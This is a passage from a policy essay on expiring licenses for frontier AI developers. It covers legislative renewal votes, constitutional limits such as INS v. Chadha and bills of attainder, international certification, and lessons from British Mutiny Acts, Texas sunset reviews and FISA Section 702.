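| Country exposed to the models, with few customers | Almost nothing | Carry on |
| Treaty body | Certification that members require for trade | Carry on, if members don't enforce it |

### What each could cut off

Most frontier developers outside China are American, so Congress could forbid their training runs anywhere in the country and much of what they do abroad, but it would depend on the president to enforce the ban. In 2024 Congress passed a law banning the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The ban took effect on January 19, 2025, and the next day President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days. He later extended the reprieve several times. An AI law could let states or injured people sue a developer that kept training after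 its license lapsed, so that enforcement wouldn't depend on the president alone.

A country that hosts a data center could cut off the center's power within hours. But the 800-gigabyte model in the earlier examples would take about 11 minutes to copy abroad over a 10-gigabit connection. The developer would lose the use of its chips, which is serious, but it would keep the model. The host would also lose rent, taxes and jobs, so its legislators would be reluctant to refuse renewal.

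The European Union could close a market of about 450 million people. Its AI Act already covers more models and a wider range of harms than any US state law, according to CSIS. A developer shut out of Europe would lose revenue but could keep training and using its models internally. Britain has a little more leverage over Google DeepMind, which is based in London, although Google could move the work to California.

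Some countries have leverage because of what they make. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most AI chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas every item on the main nuclear export-control list has at least six manufacturers. But if the Dutch parliament blocked exports of new machines, existing chips would keep running for years. The ban would also hurt every developer, including those that had done nothing wrong.

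### A vote in Sacramento

American states have moved faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois all have frontier AI laws. These require disclosure and incident reports, and Illinois also requires audits, but none requires a license. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stronger bill, S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer state bills it compared, although California's latest proposals include emergency shutdowns.

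California would have trouble forbidding a training run in Texas, but it could ban any model trained without a California license from being sold in the state, where about one in nine Americans live. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a similar California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, wherever they were raised.

A state would also need experts to tell its legislators whether a developer deserved renewal. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) argues that states lack them. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but gives no state agency explicit power to write those standards. Because developers also choose and pay their auditors, Bullock expects auditors to compete to be the least demanding. The Commerce Department has written complicated technical rules for decades and could do better if its leaders wanted to.

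Congress could also take the decision away from the states through preemption, overriding state law with federal law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House kept pursuing preemption with a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws and outlined cuts in federal money for states with burdensome ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override existing and future state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the states could go on legislating.

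The three-year bar on state laws in the June 2026 draft behind the FRONTIER Act could have blocked a state license. It applied to any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model, and development included training a model and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. Bullock thinks courts would look at what a state law did rather than how it was worded. The Supreme Court did this in 2012, when it struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law kept states from regulating.

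By the same reasoning, the draft would have voided a California license for training models, and probably also a sales ban that developers could comply with only by changing how they trained. A license covering only how companies offered finished models to the public might have survived. Bullock thinks the draft would also have overridden parts of a Texas law against AI built to produce child sexual abuse material, but he worries more about the laws it would have kept states from passing in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

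The November version of the FRONTIER Act dropped the bar, so California could hold its own renewal vote if that version passed. That seems worth allowing, at least until Congress creates its own license. If California refused renewal, the developer would lose one large market but would not have to shut down. But fifty separate votes would be expensive for developers, which is partly why Ball would prefer that Congress enact his certification plan, though states could adopt it too.

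### How Congress would have to vote

The U.S. Constitution limits how Congress can hold a renewal vote. The main case is *INS v. Chadha*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1983. Jagdish Rai Chadha, a Kenyan citizen, had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. The immigration service let him stay permanently, using a power Congress had given the Attorney General. The same law let either chamber of Congress overrule such decisions, and in 1975 the House overruled six out of 340, including Chadha's.

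The Court ruled this unconstitutional, in four steps:

1. The House's vote changed the legal rights of people outside Congress, so it was legislation.
2. Legislation has to pass both chambers and then go to the president, who can veto it.
3. The Constitution lets one chamber act alone in only a few matters, such as impeachments, appointments and treaties, and deportation isn't among them.
4. Congress had delegated the decision to the Attorney General, and had to live with that until it passed another law.

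An AI regulator that renewed a developer's license would be in the Attorney General's position, so a law could not let the House or the Senate cancel the renewal alone. One chamber also could not renew an expired license by itself. Even acting together, the two chambers would have to send either decision to the president.

| Rule in the AI law | Lawful under *Chadha*? | If Congress does nothing |
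|---|---|---|
| License continues unless one chamber objects | No | License continues |
| License ends unless one chamber approves | No | License ends |
| License continues unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval | Yes | License continues |
| License ends unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of approval | Yes | License ends |

A joint resolution goes through the same steps as a bill, including the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. In 1984, Congress began requiring a joint resolution to approve a president's plan to reorganize federal agencies. Before that, either chamber could block a plan on its own.

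The arrangement in the last row gives each chamber back much of the power it lost in *Chadha*. If the House declines to pass a renewal, it changes nobody's rights, because the earlier statute already set the date the permission ends. The Court listed "durational limits on authorizations" among the controls Congress may use. It also quoted Madison, who predicted in 1787 that the president's veto would make laws hard to repeal. Madison thought legislatures would therefore limit how long laws lasted in doubtful cases, so as to "require renewal instead of repeal".

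Under current rules, a majority of the House or 41 senators could block a renewal. The president could also veto it, and 34 senators or 146 representatives could prevent an override. Unlike William III, whose own power was up for renewal, the president would be helping to decide whether AI developers kept theirs. But a renewal law would give Congress a share in decisions that the executive now makes alone.

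### Voting on companies by name

Congress could renew all developers' licenses at once, or vote on each one separately. Belfield estimates that there may be only five to ten companies at the frontier, so separate votes would be manageable. They would also let Congress refuse one careless developer without shutting down the rest.

But a law aimed at a named company may be a bill of attainder, a law that punishes someone without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. TikTok argued that the 2024 law was a bill of attainder, and Steilen (2024), in a brief supporting TikTok, argued that judges should use history to decide whether a law punishes. The D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted that the law singled out TikTok. It assumed, without deciding, that the ban on attainders protects companies, and then considered whether the law was a punishment.

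The court used three tests for punishment. The historical test is whether the burden resembles old legislative punishments, such as confiscating property or barring someone from a profession. TikTok argued that it did, but the court compared the law to ordinary limits on what business a company may do. TikTok could also return to the American market at any time by completing a sale. The functional test is whether the burden is so out of proportion to its stated purpose that the purpose can't be the real one. The court thought it was normal to respond to a security risk by removing it. Under the motivational test, TikTok needed unmistakable evidence that Congress meant to punish it, and didn't come close to providing it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 but considered only the free speech challenge.

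An AI law that refused a named developer a license would be safest if it stated what the company had to fix and let it reapply at any time. A permanent ban would make the comparison with TikTok much weaker.

If every license expired on a fixed date, Congress could also refuse a developer by passing nothing, and there would be no new law to challenge as a bill of attainder. But if Congress passed a bill renewing five developers' licenses and leaving out a sixth developer, the sixth could argue that Congress had singled it out just as if the bill had named it.

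An AI developer that challenged a vote against renewing its license would have a useful precedent. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit struck down a law that stopped regulators from extending temporary exceptions to a media-ownership rule. Rupert Murdoch held the only such exceptions, and the court said the law struck him "with the precision of a laser beam". The court applied a stricter standard because the law burdened a publisher, and an AI developer would probably claim the same protection for what its models write. In the TikTok case, the court accepted a law that treated TikTok differently because the government had described risks specific to TikTok and Congress had also passed general rules for similar apps.

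Even a lawful vote on one company could be a bad way to decide on renewal. Justice Lewis Powell, who agreed with the result in *Chadha* but not the reasoning, thought the House had acted as a court. Chadha had no lawyer or hearing before the House. The House had his case for about a year and a half, then voted three days before its deadline, without recording the vote or distributing the resolution beforehand. A developer could lobby more effectively than Chadha could, but lobbying is a poor substitute for a hearing.

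Congress would do better to vote on the general permission and leave a regulator to renew each company's license under it. Congress would decide whether private companies should keep building frontier AI, and under what conditions. The regulator could hear evidence, give reasons and defend them in court. This division is also closer to the Mutiny Acts, under which Parliament left the trial of each soldier to officers.

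Refusing every developer is a drastic step, which makes it harder for Congress to treat the vote as a real choice. Congress could vote separately on a developer if the regulator, after a hearing, had recommended refusing its license but the president wanted to keep it licensed. The company would then need a joint resolution to continue.

### Approving the government's own AI

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026), published by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), proposes a plan that resembles the army arrangement but applies to the government's own use of AI. O'Keefe shares Davidson and colleagues' worry about AI systems replacing soldiers and civil servants who might refuse unlawful orders. Because the Senate votes on the people who run departments, O'Keefe argues, Congress should vote on AI that could do a department's work.

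Congress would first list the most easily abused government functions, such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of troops inside the country. It would ban AI from them by default, with exceptions for narrow systems and for testing. To use any other system, the president would have to describe it to Congress, including its safeguards, users and test results. The two sides would negotiate, and Congress would then permit only that system by an ordinary law. Officials who willfully broke the ban, and companies that willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

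O'Keefe suggests sunset clauses for permissions covering the riskiest systems. The plan combines a standing prohibition on the executive with exceptions that only the legislature can grant, as the Bill of Rights and the Mutiny Act did together.

The obvious objection is that Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI. O'Keefe concedes much of this but expects the alternative to be worse, and points out that early Congresses set the exact number of troops and even their daily rations. To help, Congress would get its own AI research office, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties and a shared group of experts. The office would not have to rely on CAISI, which is part of the executive branch.

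Congress would need the same office to vote on developers' licenses, but other parts of the plan would work badly for licensing. Exempting testing and development makes sense for a government department that buys AI, but those are the dangerous activities for a frontier developer. Voting on each system would also take too long. If six developers each released a model every two months, Congress would have to consider 36 bills a year.

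### Why Ireland wanted its own Mutiny Act

In the eighteenth century, Ireland had the same king as Britain but its own Parliament. The British Mutiny Act had long covered the troops stationed there, but by 1780 many Irish politicians denied that British statutes could bind Ireland. The Irish Parliament therefore passed its own mutiny bill.

Irish bills had to go to the king's advisers in the Privy Councils in Dublin and London, who could change them. The Irish Parliament could then only accept or reject the result, according to Capper, McCormick and Dawson (2025), in *Constitutional Change, Law and Grattan's Parliament*. The mutiny bill came back from England without an end date, and the government pushed it through the Irish Parliament over what Library Ireland's *The Dawn (1779-1782)* describes as resolute opposition.

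The Crown could now discipline an army in Ireland for as long as it liked. This endangered Britain too, because if Westminster had not renewed its own Mutiny Act, the king could still have kept disciplined regiments across the Irish Sea. Henry Grattan, who led the opposition, wrote a pamphlet on the subject, *Observations on the Mutiny Bill*. In February 1782, delegates from 143 corps of Volunteers, a part-time force raised to defend Ireland, met at Dungannon and declared a permanent mutiny bill unconstitutional.

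In May 1782 the Crown agreed to limit the Irish Mutiny Act to two years, as Library Ireland's *Grattan's Parliament, 1782* records. A law passed in July stopped the Privy Councils from altering Irish bills, although London's could still veto them. Capper and colleagues doubt that the reforms of 1782 changed much in practice, but they base this on economic laws. The reforms did matter for the army, because London could no longer remove the end date from an Irish mutiny bill. It could only block the whole bill, which would leave the Crown without its courts-martial.

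A developer could use a permanent license abroad to avoid renewal at home, as the Crown could have used the Irish Act. If Congress let the developer's license lapse, the company might move its weights and staff to a country whose licenses never expire. Congress could reduce this risk by banning the export of weights without a current license and by making chip exports to a country depend on that country's rules.

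The Irish also had unusual leverage. The Volunteers had about 100,000 men, and Britain had just lost an army at Yorktown. Few countries that now worry about American AI could apply comparable pressure.

### Certifying countries

An international body could check that no country let developers avoid stricter licensing rules by moving there. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country would license and inspect its own developers, and the organization would check whether the country's rules met a minimum standard.

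Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them advanced chips. To be certified, a country might have to write these refusals into its own law. Enforcement would then be automatic unless governments acted together to prevent it. Trager and colleagues borrow from existing bodies that check countries' aviation, shipping and money-laundering rules.

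Belfield prefers a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency that would monitor companies and data centers and might inspect them itself. A separate agreement would keep advanced chips from countries without certified rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly contrasts a domestic regulator, whose authority stops at the border, with a treaty body that could inspect sites in every member country. But governments may not want foreign inspectors near their best models. Trager and colleagues would leave inspections to national regulators partly for this reason.

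Neither plan requires a legislature to renew anything. The organization could let a country keep its certificate only if its developers' permissions expired regularly and its own legislature voted on renewing them. The certificate could expire too. Requiring a legislative vote would work poorly in China, where the National People's Congress has never voted down a bill at its full annual session.

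Differences in national law would also make an agreement between countries harder. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that some countries ban certain uses of AI outright, while others permit them under conditions. An agreement written for one approach would be hard to apply under the other. France, Germany, Singapore, Chile and Peru use only outright bans, so an expiring permission would be a new kind of AI rule for them.

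The United States would be the hardest country to discipline. If the organization withdrew its certificate, American developers would still have their data centers, their home market and chips designed by American companies. The Senate would also have to approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote before the country could join.

### Should foreign legislatures have a veto?

People outside the United States have a good claim to some say in renewal. Trager and colleagues point out that AI could help someone design a pathogen in one country and release it in another, and that not everyone with a stake has meaningful representation. Members of Congress answer to American voters and may give little weight to harm in Kenya or Denmark. A foreign legislature might also refuse to renew a developer's license when the US government had become too dependent on that developer to judge it fairly.

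A government with no concerns about safety could still use a veto to bargain, demanding a data center, cheap access or a copy of the weights in return for its vote. China has already used its export rules to obstruct an American law. The D.C. Circuit found that those rules appeared to be one of the main obstacles to selling TikTok, but refused to let them make the American law unconstitutional. A formal veto would be much stronger than an export rule, and American courts might not let a foreign parliament end an American company's license.

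Giving more legislatures a veto would also make a lapse more likely. Suppose that 20 foreign legislatures voted every year and each had an independent 5% chance of refusing. If any one of them could end the license, the chance of a lapse would be 64% a year (1 − 0.95²⁰). If it took three refusals, the chance would fall to about 7.5%, and if it took five, to about 0.3%. Real legislatures would react to the same scandals, so several refusals in the same year would be more likely than this calculation implies. That is a reason to require several, because alarm shared by several legislatures is better evidence of danger than one government's complaint.

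A foreign legislature should control what happens in its own territory, including sales and data centers. Beyond that, objections from abroad could shorten an American license without ending it. For example, if five governments on an agreed list formally objected, the license might expire in 90 days instead of at the end of the year, and Congress would have to vote again. Because one objection would not be enough, a single government would have little to offer in exchange for favors. Congress would still make the final decision, but it could not ignore the objections for as long. The Supreme Court has long allowed Congress to pass laws that take effect when a foreign country does something, such as raise a tariff, though nobody has tested a law like this one.

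## Why do renewals become formalities, and what prevents it?

A legislature's vote on renewing AI licenses restrains developers only if members might refuse. The British Parliament still renews the law that governs its forces, and almost nobody opposes the renewal. American presidents and regulators also renew nearly everything they review. Expiry dates have had more effect in Texas, which applies them to state agencies, and on Section 702, the American surveillance law that lapsed in June 2026.

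### How rarely anyone refuses

On 2 July 2025 the House of Commons debated an order to keep the Armed Forces Act in force for another year. The debate took about an hour. The minister opened it at 14:53 and began the closing speech at 15:45, according to the transcript from Parallel Parliament (2025). TheyWorkForYou's *Approve* (2025) records that MPs agreed to the order without a vote. Six members of the Lords spoke about it in committee on 15 July, according to Hansard. The full House of Lords approved it six days later, and the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces Act 2006 (Continuation) Order 2025 Debate* (2025) is a few lines long.

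Even an hour was more than the Commons debate needed, because a small committee usually holds it. In June 2023, fifteen MPs and a chair attended one such debate. Hansard's *Draft Armed Forces Act 2006 (Continuation) Order 2023* (2023) shows that three of them spoke, each from a different party, and that all three supported the order.

MPs spent much of both debates on other subjects, such as military housing, cadets and the prosecution of veterans. In 2023 Labour's defense spokesman, Luke Pollard, promised that a Labour government would appoint an independent commissioner to take up soldiers' complaints. By 2025 Pollard was the minister asking for renewal, and Parliament was considering a bill to give the commissioner powers. So the yearly debate is of some use for questioning ministers, although nobody uses it to threaten to refuse renewal.

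Renewal is even weaker for American national emergencies, because the president does it alone. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it 45 years later. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, by 245 to 182 in the House and 59 to 41 in the Senate. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

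Regulators hardly ever refuse either. By the mid-2020s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had renewed the original licenses of about 90 reactors and had rejected no application on its merits. It mostly asks whether the owner can manage aging equipment and environmental effects for another 20 years, which is a much narrower question than whether the plant should exist. The Federal Communications Commission renews well over 99% of broadcast licenses. Until 1996 a rival could apply for a station's license when it came up for renewal, which gave the rival a reason to look for evidence against the owner. Congress then barred the commission from considering rivals unless it had first refused the existing owner.

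The renewal rate can be high even when renewal is more than a formality, because companies that fear refusal may fix their problems beforehand and those that expect to lose may not apply. A better test is whether the terms change at renewal.

### How Congress got around its two-year limit

The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so every newly elected House gets to decide again. For more than a century, Congress complied by funding the army every year, including its guns, horses and uniforms.

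In 1904 Henry Hoyt, the Solicitor General, wrote a three-page opinion that the limit covered money to "raise and support" an army but not money to equip it. According to Just Security, this left the limit applying to little more than soldiers' pay. In 1941, when Congress debated a law to send arms to Britain and other allies, some Republicans rejected Hoyt's reading and won a two-year end date for part of the law. But in 1948 an Attorney General's opinion endorsed Hoyt's reading and exempted the new Air Force from the limit.

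For decades this made little difference, because Congress kept approving most military funding annually. Then in 2025 it included $156 billion of four-year military funding in a large tax and spending law. By Just Security's rough estimate, the share of military funding that falls within the two-year limit dropped from 83% to 68%. Some of the new money pays for holding immigrants at Fort Bliss, an army base in Texas, through September 2029, so a House elected in 2026 could not stop that operation by withholding new money.

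A Just Security article argues for reviving the limit. Contractors would charge more for the risk of losing their funding, which the article estimates would cost at most $20.3 billion a year, or about 2.4% of defense spending.

An AI license could lose its expiry date in the same two ways. A government lawyer might decide that "training" does not include improving a finished model, or Congress might slip a five-year renewal into a budget bill. Clear definitions would help prevent the first. An ordinary statute cannot stop a later Congress from passing a longer renewal, and even the army limit, which is in the Constitution, has eroded.

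### Where an expiry date changed something

Texas gives most of its state agencies an end date, usually 12 years away. An agency closes after that date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. Since 1977 the Sunset Advisory Commission has reviewed each agency beforehand. Its *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews, after which the state abolished 42 agencies and programs outright (7% of reviews) and merged or transferred another 54 (9%).

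Those percentages understate the risk to agencies that the legislature can abolish, because they include reviews of bodies that it can't. Of the 12 entities in the 2024–25 cycle, nine were exempt from abolition, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025). One of the other three, the Texas Lottery Commission, closed on September 1, 2025, after reviewers found it passive and the legislature passed neither of the bills to continue it. The lottery itself moved to another department and has its own new end date in 2029.

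Most of the change in Texas comes through revised terms. The commission reports that 80% of its recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law. That figure is the commission's own count, and it may avoid recommending changes that legislators would reject. Ten of its 12 members are legislators, which probably also raises the rate. Still, the yearly British order produces no comparable list of changes.

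The Texas system can also threaten agencies that nobody wants to close. In 2009 the bill to continue the transportation department failed, and the legislature had to hold a short special session to save the department, according to the Texas Comptroller.

Section 702 is a harder case. Congress created it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The program also picks up Americans' messages, and critics want the FBI to get a warrant before searching for them. In 2024 an amendment to require a warrant failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. To win over doubters, House leaders cut the renewal from five years to two.

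In April 2026, House leaders could not pass either a five-year renewal or the 18-month one that Trump had demanded, so Congress extended the law to April 30 instead (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). On April 29, the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year version with tougher criminal penalties and a requirement that the FBI write down its reasons for searching Americans' data, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). That bill did not become law. Hours before the deadline, Congress passed a second extension, this one for 45 days, which the House approved 261 to 111 (Michigan Public, 2026).

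In early June, seven Republicans joined the Democrats to block an extension in the Senate, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On June 11, the day before the law expired, the House rejected another short extension by 198 to 218. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that nineteen Republicans voted no, some of them over privacy, and that most Democrats voted no because Trump had chosen Bill Pulte to run the intelligence agencies temporarily. Hours after the vote, Trump announced Jay Clayton as his nominee for the permanent job, and Pulte was in charge only briefly.

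The deadline probably gave Democrats some leverage over that appointment, though Trump may have had other reasons. The deadline has not produced a warrant requirement. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the law, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The law's supporters hoped to add it to the annual defense bill before the new Congress met. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, expected the incoming Democratic majority to reform the program instead. Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic, told Sledge that month that reform had never felt so close.

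Refusal was easier because existing court approvals let collection continue until March 2027. Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, guessed before the lapse that the program would probably continue. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, was less sure, since no court had tested the idea. But the Congressional Research Service found some precedent for it. After an earlier surveillance law expired in 2008, the surveillance court ruled that it could still enforce orders the government had issued under that law.

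That transition clause made the lapse much less powerful, but it also let members vote no without feeling that they had blinded the intelligence agencies overnight. An AI license that ends in stages could make voting no easier in the same way but weaken the lapse less, by stopping new training at once while letting hospitals keep their service for a few months.

### Why legislators stop deciding

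The simplest reason renewals become formalities is that legislators get no new information. When the British order comes up for debate, no outside body reports on how commanders used their powers of punishment during the year. MPs get a short explanatory memorandum on what the order does. The order itself gives them nothing to argue about, so they discuss other topics, such as cadets.

MPs also can't amend the order, only approve or reject it. In 2025 the opposition's spokesman, Mark Francois, explained that if they rejected it, officers and courts-martial could no longer punish anyone for disobeying a lawful command. He called this very undesirable and said the opposition would certainly not vote against the order. An MP with a modest complaint about military justice would have to risk discipline in all three services to press it.

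When a chamber can only renew licenses or let them lapse, members who want something in between can end up voting for renewal because a lapse seems worse. Suppose that in a 100-seat chamber, 40 members want full renewal of AI licenses, 35 want the licenses to lapse, and 25 want a freeze, under which developers could keep their present models but not train larger ones. If the only choice is renewal or lapse, and the 25 think a lapse would be worse, the licenses are renewed by 65 to 35. If a freeze were also an option, and were the second choice of everyone else, it would beat full renewal by 60 to 40 and a lapse by 65 to 35. The vote for renewal would look like solid support for the developers, even though 60 members would have preferred to restrain them.

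Late votes make this worse. When Congress has only hours left, it has no time to negotiate new terms, and the easiest thing to pass is an extension of the old ones. Congress passed both Section 702 extensions in April 2026 this way. In June the House was about to leave for a recess and went home without settling the matter. The Senate had done the same in 2023, when the chemical-plant law expired.

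Finally, governments come to depend on what they are renewing. The American government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to a June 2026 report from Michigan Public. Britain has no substitute for its army. Governments will probably come to depend on frontier AI too. A lapse in the first year of a license might inconvenience some software companies, but by the tenth year it could stop tax collection, hospital record-keeping and much of the military's planning. A legislator who doubted the developers' safety would then still hesitate to vote against renewal.

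### Remedies and the causes they address

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent report before the vote | No new information | Legislators can ignore it |
| Guaranteed floor vote | Last-minute deadlines | Each chamber can change its own rules |
| Bill open to amendment | All-or-nothing votes | Members may add unrelated demands |
| Partial renewal | All-or-nothing votes, and dependence | Harder to enforce than a full stop |
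| Staggered dates | Dependence, and crowded deadlines | More votes, and gaps between permissions |
| Rising majorities | Members renewing out of habit | A minority can end the license |

No published plan appears to combine these for AI developers, so their use here is an inference from other fields.

An independent report can help keep renewal from becoming a formality, and Texas has the most developed model. An agency first evaluates itself. Staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission then investigate and publish a report, and the commission holds a public hearing on it and votes on what to recommend. The commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) explains that comments are confidential until the staff report comes out and public after that. An AI version would especially need the confidential stage, because the most useful witnesses may be engineers who still work for the developer.

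Texas law also bars people from serving as public members of the commission if they work for a business that the agency under review regulates, or own more than 10% of one. A 10% limit is far too loose for AI developers, because even a 0.01% stake in a company worth $1 trillion is worth $100 million. Reviewers should hold no shares in developers or their suppliers.

The law should fix the questions in advance so that the office can't produce a bland summary. The questions could include what the company's largest training run was, which incidents it reported late, whether it fixed what the last report criticized, and who could run its best model without a second person's approval. The office should also estimate what a lapse would cost and which services could switch to an alternative. Legislators will hear frightening figures from the developers and need somebody neutral to check those figures.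 The congressional AI office that O'Keefe proposed could do this work.

Party leaders normally decide which bills reach the floor and when, but Congress sometimes guarantees a vote by law. Under the National Emergencies Act, a committee has 15 days to report a resolution ending an emergency, and the full chamber then has three days to vote. Opponents of the 2019 border emergency used this procedure to get recorded votes that the Senate's leaders would have preferred to avoid.

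The same Act shows how such a guarantee can fail. In March 2025 the House's Republican majority wanted to avoid voting on the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico. It adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days under the Act, so the 15 days never ran out. The Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules, so no statute can prevent a chamber from doing this.

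An expiring license is somewhat better protected, because it would lapse if leaders stopped the clock on its renewal bill. A guaranteed vote would also protect developers from obstruction. The chemical-plant program expired because a few senators could keep its renewal bill from coming up. With a guaranteed vote and a time limit on debate, 41 senators could no longer block renewal of an AI license, and refusing it would take half the chamber. Lapses would be rarer, and each would result from a decision not to renew.

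For most of the history of these renewals, Parliament renewed military law by passing a yearly bill that members could amend. In 1868 they used the yearly Mutiny Act to abolish flogging in the army in peacetime. In 1930 they used its successor to abolish the death penalty for desertion, which Parliament had introduced in the first Mutiny Act 241 years earlier. Neither change required anyone to threaten the army's existence.

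Britain moved to its present mix of five-yearly bills and yearly orders in 1955. The bills still get detailed attention. The transcript of *Armed Forces Bill* shows a committee of MPs going through the current one line by line in March 2026. A legislature that wants a yearly decision on AI should therefore renew by bill rather than by order, even if the bill is only a page long.

Guaranteeing a vote while allowing amendments is awkward, because opponents could propose hundreds. When Congress promises a quick vote on a trade agreement, for instance, it usually forbids amendments. An AI law could allow each party ten amendments in each chamber and require them to concern the license. The relevance rule would matter most for keeping the renewal itself out of larger bills. A senator who wanted Section 702 to lapse would find it much harder to vote against renewal if it were part of a defense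 bill that also set soldiers' pay.

Amendments help only if members of Congress can renew some parts of a license without the others. Texas could keep its lottery when it closed its Lottery Commission because another department could run it. An AI license could likewise have separate clauses for training, internal use and service to the public, each with its own expiry date. Congress could then refuse to renew the training clause but renew the one for public service, so hospitals could keep using their models.

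The law could define the freeze in the earlier example as a ceiling on training compute. If a developer's largest model had been trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a frozen license would allow safety repairs but no model above that figure. Developers could still build better models under the ceiling as methods improved, but progress would be slower. The freeze would at least let a worried majority vote for a restriction that didn't severely disrupt the economy.

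**Staggered expiry dates** spread out the reviews. Texas has 134 entities on its schedule and reviews an average of 22 every two years, so the legislature never has to consider them all at once. Congress would have only one general AI permission to renew, but the regulator could stagger the licenses issued under it. If six developers held one-year licenses, one could expire every two months. A refusal would then affect one company while five others could take over its customers, and the regulator's staff would have steady work rather than a yearly rush.

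Letting the parts of the permission expire on different dates is riskier. If permission to train lapsed in June but permission for internal use ran until December, the developer could spend six months using its idle training chips to run its best model for its own staff. The permissions for training and for using models to build AI should therefore expire on the same day. Permission to serve the public could safely expire later.

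A license that ends just before a recess or a national election invites a last-minute extension.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

In 2004, Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a tougher remedy for emergency powers after a terrorist attack. He worried that legislators would grant these powers in a panic and then keep renewing them out of habit. His plan would let the president act alone for only a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for about two months. Another two months would take 60% of the votes, the next two 70%, and every two-month extension after that 80%.

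In a 100-seat chamber with every member voting, it would work like this:

| Vote | Share needed | Votes to continue | Votes to end it | Emergency then runs to about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Majority | 51 | 50 | Month 2 |
| Second | 60% | 60 | 41 | Month 4 |
| Third | 70% | 70 | 31 | Month 6 |
| Fourth and later | 80% | 80 | 21 | Two more months each time |

Suppose 65 members support the emergency throughout. It survives the first two votes and fails the third, so it ends after about four months even though nobody has changed their mind. To keep it, the government would have to win over five more members, probably by making concessions. If the rule had applied to the border emergency of 2019, which only 41 senators voted to keep, that emergency would have ended at the first vote.

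Applied to yearly AI licenses, the same percentages would let 50 members of a 100-member legislature block renewal in the first year and 21 in the fourth. Ackerman's scheme suits emergencies because they are supposed to end, and a country should need a very good reason to extend one beyond a year. But a licensed industry might reasonably operate for decades. By the fourth vote, 79 members could think the developers safe and useful and still lose to 21 who disagreed or wanted something in return for their votes.

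Requiring rising majorities would also do little to prevent the kind of formality seen in Britain. Nobody opposed the 2025 order, so it would have passed even if the required majority had been 80% or 100%. Such requirements work when a sizable minority already objects, but dependence leads objectors to fall silent.

They also face a legal problem. If Congress wrote the percentages into an AI law, a later Congress could repeal them by a simple majority, or either chamber could set them aside under its power over its own rules. The second step would change nothing in the Senate, where most bills already need 60 votes to end debate.

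The rising majorities seem more promising if Congress applies them only to short extensions and lets a full renewal bill pass by a simple majority at any time. The first 30-day extension would need 51 votes out of 100, the second 60 and the third 70. If 55 members supported the developers, they could get one extra month but not two. After that they would have to vote on a full renewal, with the report available and amendments allowed. Forty-one opponents could force that vote, but they couldn't end the license if the other 59 members wanted to keep it.

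### A calendar for one renewal

The Texas process takes almost two years from an agency's self-evaluation to the legislature's vote, which is too long for a one-year license. The illustrative calendar below compresses it into three months. It assumes a general permission that expires on June 16, 2028, when Congress would normally be in session and the November election would be almost five months away.

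| Date in 2028 | What happens | If someone misses the date |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Evidence deadline: developers submit incident records, a list of training runs and an account of internal use | The independent office names the developer in its report |
| March 6 | The office publishes its report and three draft bills: full renewal, a freeze, and an orderly lapse | Committees question the office's director in public |
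| March 13–31 | Committees hear from developers, critics, the regulator and major customers | The bills move on without hearings |
| April 7 | Committees choose a bill and finish amending it | The office's freeze bill goes to the floor |
| April 24 | Floor debate begins, with up to ten amendments from each party | Any member can call up the bill |
| May 1 | Final vote in each chamber | Congress can pass one 30-day extension by simple majority |
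| May 19 | The chambers agree on one text and send it to the president | The permission expires on June 16 |

The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, which takes the process to May 31. Congress would then have about two weeks to override a veto before the permission ended.

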